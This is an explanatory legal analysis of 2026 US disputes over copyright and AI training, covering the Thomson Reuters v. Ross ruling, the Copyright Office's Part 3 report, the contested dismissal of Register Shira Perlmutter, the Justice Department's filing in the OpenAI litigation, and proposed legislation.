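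The federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. It was the first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. It had advertised its product by comparing it with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

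*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, treated the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use. The ruling supports the office's view that a developer has a weak fair use case when its product serves the same customers as the works it copied. It also shows that a developer can lose even if its output contains none of the owner's text. But a general chatbot does not replace any one book as directly as ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw, so the decision may not help novelists much.

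### The dispute over market dilution

Meta had told the office that the fourth factor does not address harm from competing works "of the same type." It cited a case in which a company copied video game code to make its own compatible games. The court did not count the new competition against fair use.

Sag (2026) has since raised a more basic objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side in the New York litigation against OpenAI. He argued that individual rights are a poor fit for "speculative collective harms". A novelist can sue only over the use of her own books. If a developer had left them out, its model would probably write nearly as well and just as many AI novels would reach the market. Meta similarly said in *Kadrey* that no individual text materially contributes to a model's performance. Sag still accepted that indirect substitution for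 an author's expression might count in some circumstances.

The copyright writer David Newhoff gave the office one of the clearest defences of a broad view of harm, arguing that copyright exists to promote authorship, so a use that threatens authorship as a whole cannot serve that purpose. Chhabria reasoned that earlier fair use cases did not involve a technology that could produce competing works on this scale, so the fact that they did not address dilution proves little.

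Newhoff explains why society might want to prevent dilution, but does not show that copying one author's book caused it. Sag's objection is therefore strong against a lawsuit by a few novelists, but weaker when the plaintiffs together own a large share of the training data, because a model trained without any of their works might be noticeably worse.

The OpenAI litigation could test this. It combines cases by authors and news publishers, and the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. He allowed 56 outside briefs on November 6, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Several of them argue against the market dilution theory. The Copyright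 Alliance (2026) opposed OpenAI, arguing that training is not transformative, that strong licensing markets already exist and that OpenAI's reliance on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* is misplaced. Stein had not ruled by November 11.

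## Why was the Register dismissed, and what became of the report?

Shira Perlmutter says that President Donald Trump dismissed her because he disagreed with Part 3. The timing supports her claim, but no court has ruled on his reasons, and her lawsuit is mainly about whether he had the power to dismiss her. She was still Register in the autumn of 2026. By then the Justice Department had urged a federal judge to reject her office's theory of market dilution.

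### The dismissals of May 2025

Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025, and Robert Newlen became acting Librarian under the Library's rules. The Copyright Office released Part 3 on May 9. The next day, the White House Presidential Personnel Office emailed Perlmutter that her position was "terminated effective immediately", according to the *Order* (2025) of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

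Trump then named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, acting Librarian, and Blanche named another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, acting Register. Perlmutter sued on May 22. She told the trial court that, as far as she knew, nobody at the Library had recognised Blanche, and that she was still Register and had to carry out her duties.

### Did the report cause the dismissal?

Perlmutter alleged in her lawsuit that Trump disagreed with the substance of Part 3, and pointed to statements he made afterwards. At a hearing in July 2025, her lawyer suggested that Trump "sought to sideline her" to stop her from advising Congress on AI training, and noted how soon the dismissal had followed the report, according to Law360. Joseph Morelle and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrats on two House committees, have since backed her appeal. Their lawyers, Wydra, Gorod and colleagues (2026), wrote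 in *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle* that the attempt to remove her was "seemingly in response" to the report.

The timing allows for other explanations. Trump had dismissed Hayden before Part 3 came out, so he was already changing the Library's leadership and may have planned to replace the Register too. The office may also have hurried the report out because Hayden's dismissal put Perlmutter's job in doubt, although the office cited inquiries from Congress. But the White House sent the dismissal email on a Saturday, apparently before Trump had his own acting Librarian who could dismiss her. That haste is easier to understand if the report prompted it.

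The email gave no reason. When the government took the case to the Supreme Court, it mentioned Perlmutter's allegation in its account of the facts, but its legal argument did not depend on Trump's motive. It argued that the Register serves at will, so whoever has the power to remove her does not need a reason.

Judge Florence Pan of the D.C. Circuit came closest to accepting Perlmutter's account. She mostly described it as an allegation, but once wrote that Perlmutter could likely establish that Trump's disapproval of her work had motivated the removal. Pan made that prediction early in the case, before any trial.

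### Was Blanche really the acting Librarian?

The government's main argument is that Blanche removed Perlmutter by appointing Perkins in her place. Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2025), in *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction*, noted that Perlmutter accepted that a President can dismiss the Librarian without giving a reason, and that a Librarian can dismiss the Register in the same way. The dispute is about whether Trump could make Blanche acting Librarian without a Senate vote.

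Trump relied on the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which lets a President temporarily fill certain vacant posts with an official whom the Senate has already confirmed for another job. This power applies only to posts in an "Executive agency", a term that covers executive departments, government corporations and any "independent establishment" in the executive branch.

Perlmutter argues that the Library of Congress is none of these. Many federal employment laws list the Library separately from "Executive agency", which would be unnecessary if the Library were one. An ethics law expressly places the Library in the legislative branch.

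The government answers that the Library carries out copyright law, and that carrying out laws is the executive branch's job. It argues that the ethics law treats the Library as legislative only for the purposes of that law. It compares the Library to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The ethics law also puts that office in the legislative branch, although the general definition counts it as an independent establishment.

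This comparison arguably helps Perlmutter more. Congress did not name the Library in the general definition, but it did name the Government Accountability Office, which suggests that it did not expect a body so close to Congress to qualify automatically.

The government also makes an argument that does not depend on Blanche. In *Reply in Support of Application for Stay*, Sauer (2025) argued that the President normally removes lower officials through the heads of their departments, but must be able to remove them himself when a department has no head. Otherwise, nobody answerable to him could remove the Register, even for misconduct, until the Senate confirmed a new Librarian.

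Wydra and colleagues cite *Ex parte Hennen* (1839), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a President who is not responsible for appointing an officer "has certainly no power to remove" him. They argue that Trump should nominate a Librarian, who could then replace Perlmutter. Howe reports in *Federal official challenges Trump administration's power to fire her* that Perlmutter has warned that, under the government's theory, a President could dismiss a department head to create a vacancy and then use it to take over powers that Congress gave to someone else. The government's warning about a Register whom nobody can remove is weaker because Trump himself created the vacancy in the Librarian's office.

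### Does the Register advise Congress or execute the law?

The Register advises Congress, as she did in Part 3. She also rules on applications for registration, issues regulations with the Librarian's approval, and gives legal interpretations that bind the judges who set royalty rates. Sauer argued that these last three tasks are executive. He added that if the Librarian were a legislative official, Hayden would have had no constitutional power to appoint Perlmutter.

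Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions support the government's position. In 2012, in a case about the royalty judges, the court called the Library "undoubtedly" a component of the executive branch. In 2024, it described the Library's work as a copyright regulator in similar terms.

In the Supreme Court, Perlmutter put less weight on whether her work was executive. She argued that the case depends on whether Congress organised the Library as an "Executive agency". This argument is better because it does not require a court to treat rulemaking and registration decisions as non-executive work.

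### How the case reached the Supreme Court

Between May and August 2025, Judge Timothy Kelly refused three times to protect Perlmutter's position while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*. He did not decide whether the dismissal was lawful. In his main ruling, on July 30, he held that she had not shown "irreparable harm", meaning harm that a later victory could not put right. He relied on *Trump v. Wilcox*, a case about a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. The Supreme Court reasoned there that the government risks more from a dismissed officer who keeps exercising executive power than the officer does from being kept out of the job.

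The D.C. Circuit disagreed, two to one, on September 10 and ordered Blanche, Perkins and White House officials not to interfere with Perlmutter's work during her appeal. Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, thought the removal was probably unlawful because the vacancies law probably did not cover the Library. She also thought the Register probably lacked "substantial" executive power, which made *Wilcox* a poor guide.

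Pan found irreparable harm in the circumstances of the dismissal. If Perlmutter's allegations were true, the President had punished an adviser to Congress for her advice while Congress was considering what to do about AI. Pan compared this to a President "trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". Trump's motive was therefore important to whether Perlmutter could stay in office during the appeal, though it matters little to whether he had the power to remove her.

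Judge Justin Walker dissented, arguing that *Wilcox* applies to any officer with executive power, no matter how much. In his view, Perlmutter also could not avoid that ruling by showing that her dismissal was probably illegal, because the Supreme Court had written in it about a "wrongfully removed" officer. Pan pointed out that Walker did not dispute that Perlmutter was likely to win in the end. The judges split by appointing president. President Biden appointed Pan and Childs, and Trump appointed Walker. Publishers Weekly noted that Trump also appointed Kelly.

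Walker's reading of *Wilcox* is plausible if the Register's executive work is enough for the ruling to apply to her. But the labour board's members had claimed that a statute protected them from dismissal without good cause, while Perlmutter claims only that the wrong person dismissed her.

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case, and the government asked the Supreme Court on October 27 to suspend the injunction. It argued that the standoff was causing confusion about copyrights. In another lawsuit, a party had claimed that the office's actions were void because Trump had validly removed Perlmutter, and lawyers had questioned whether registration certificates issued without a signature were valid. Sauer did not endorse these claims, but cited them as reasons for the justices to step in.

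Howe reports in *Supreme Court defers decision on whether Trump can fire head* that on November 26 the Court put off its decision until it had ruled on the dismissals of Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission and Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve. Justice Clarence Thomas would have granted the government's request at once.

### What the Slaughter and Cook rulings mean for her

The Court decided both cases on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held that presidents can remove members of agency boards even when a statute requires good cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, it held that a member of the Federal Reserve's board should receive at least some process before removal.

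The next day, the Supreme Court denied the government's request in Perlmutter's case, which left the injunction in force. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* reported that the two-sentence order was "not a ruling on the merits", so it settled none of the legal questions.

*Slaughter* makes it harder to argue that the Register has little executive power. Law professor Blake Reid (2026) notes in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* that the Court treated both rulemaking and in-house adjudication as executive. But he doubts that the ruling gives the government a way to win. A statute limited the President's power to remove Slaughter, and the Court could set that limit aside. No statute stops a properly appointed Librarian from dismissing the Register, and the Constitution expressly allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower officers.

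Wydra and colleagues find some support for Perlmutter in *Slaughter* too, because the Court recognised that Congress can create officers to help it with its own functions. The part of her job that produced the AI report fits that description better than registration does.

Perlmutter relied on *Cook* in the brief she filed with the D.C. Circuit on August 31, according to Robertson's *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing* (2026). The government answered that the decision does not entitle her to stay in office during the case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*, from about the start of October. An obvious weakness of the comparison with Cook is that the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case with a history of independence, while the Library's independence, as Reid argues, has depended on presidents choosing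 not to interfere.

The D.C. Circuit set an October 30 deadline for the last briefs and seems not to have ruled by early December. Both sides have also asked Kelly to decide the whole case without a trial. A win in either court might not protect Perlmutter for long, because Reid sees no legal obstacle to a new Librarian replacing her once the Senate confirms one.

### Where Part 3 stands

The office promised a final version of Part 3 but had apparently not published one by November 2026, when the Congressional Research Service still cited the pre-publication version. In September 2025, the D.C. Circuit mentioned that the office was reportedly finalising separate work on liability for infringing AI output, which Part 3 had left for later. The injunction protects Perlmutter's ability to finish both, though others in the government remain free to disagree with her.

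In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for AI legislation. The administration wrote that it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, but it acknowledged the arguments against this and favoured letting the courts decide. It also suggested that Congress consider allowing copyright owners to negotiate licences collectively without breaking antitrust law. This was close to Part 3, in which the office had asked for guidance on the same antitrust problem.

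### The Justice Department takes OpenAI's side

The Justice Department went further on September 1, 2026, when it filed a 20-page statement of interest in the New York litigation against OpenAI. Such a statement gives the government's view in a lawsuit between other parties. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), the department argued that training language models is highly transformative and urged Judge Sidney Stein to find it fair use. The department did not claim that the same argument necessarily covers the models' output.

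The department called the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". It argued, contrary to Part 3, that harm from a model's future outputs is not relevant to whether the training was fair use. In a footnote, the department wrote that Perlmutter's "understanding" did not "warrant deference".

The footnote is right that Stein does not have to defer to Part 3, but he is also free to disagree with the Justice Department and can compare their reasoning. The two partly agree on training itself, since the office also thought that training a general-purpose model would often be transformative. They differ mainly on how much the effects on authors should count afterwards.

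Much of the department's case was about economic policy. It argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to license everything they train on, so a ruling against OpenAI would leave them with an oligopoly. It also argued that licensing fees would act mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media", and that American developers would be at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright.

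The concern about small developers is reasonable, and the office had heard similar warnings about cost. But it is an odd reason to excuse OpenAI and Microsoft, which are among the companies most able to pay.

Publishers objected to the idea that enforcing copyright would be too cumbersome and would threaten America's lead in AI, according to *Scoop*, a report by Fischer and Flynn (2026) for the news site Axios. Vivek Shah, the head of the publisher Ziff Davis, which is suing OpenAI, called the government's argument muddled. The department complained about the burden of licensing but took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible. Shah has a financial interest in the answer, but he identifies a real gap. The office counts lost licence fees against a developer only where licensing is feasible, so the department left one of Part 3's central questions unanswered.

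Fischer and Flynn's unnamed sources told them that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The department's senior officials signed it, but no career antitrust lawyers did, which was unusual for such a statement. Both offices declined to comment, and the department did not respond. If the sources are right, the government took a position on AI training without consulting the Copyright Office, which had spent almost two years studying it.

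### What Congress might change

H.R. 6028, the House-passed bill to let the President appoint the Register, would settle much of the argument about who controls the office. It would transfer several of the Librarian's powers over copyright to the Register. It would also give Congress more control over the Library, including the Congressional Research Service. Reid suggests this added control could appeal to lawmakers after Hayden's dismissal, even if it meant handing the Copyright Office to the administration.

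The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the Senate to reject the bill. In an article for the group that appears on Techdirt's *library of congress* page, Joe Mullin argued that the bill would make an already influential office more political and weaken the few checks that protect the public interest. He also wrote that the current office has not been a neutral advocate and that it bungled its report on AI.

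His objection is persuasive on the office's advice to Congress. A Register who owed her job to the President might hesitate to publish a report like Part 3, even if Congress had asked for it. The bill's supporters have a stronger case on registration and regulations, because this is executive work and arguably should be controlled by someone accountable to voters. Congress could separate the advisory work from the executive work, but H.R. 6028 would keep them together.

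Another bill, the CLEAR Act, introduced by Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis in February 2026, would give the office more to do. Developers would have to notify the Register of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a generative model, and the office would keep a public database of the notices. An illustrator or novelist would then not have to sue a company to find out whether it had used their work.
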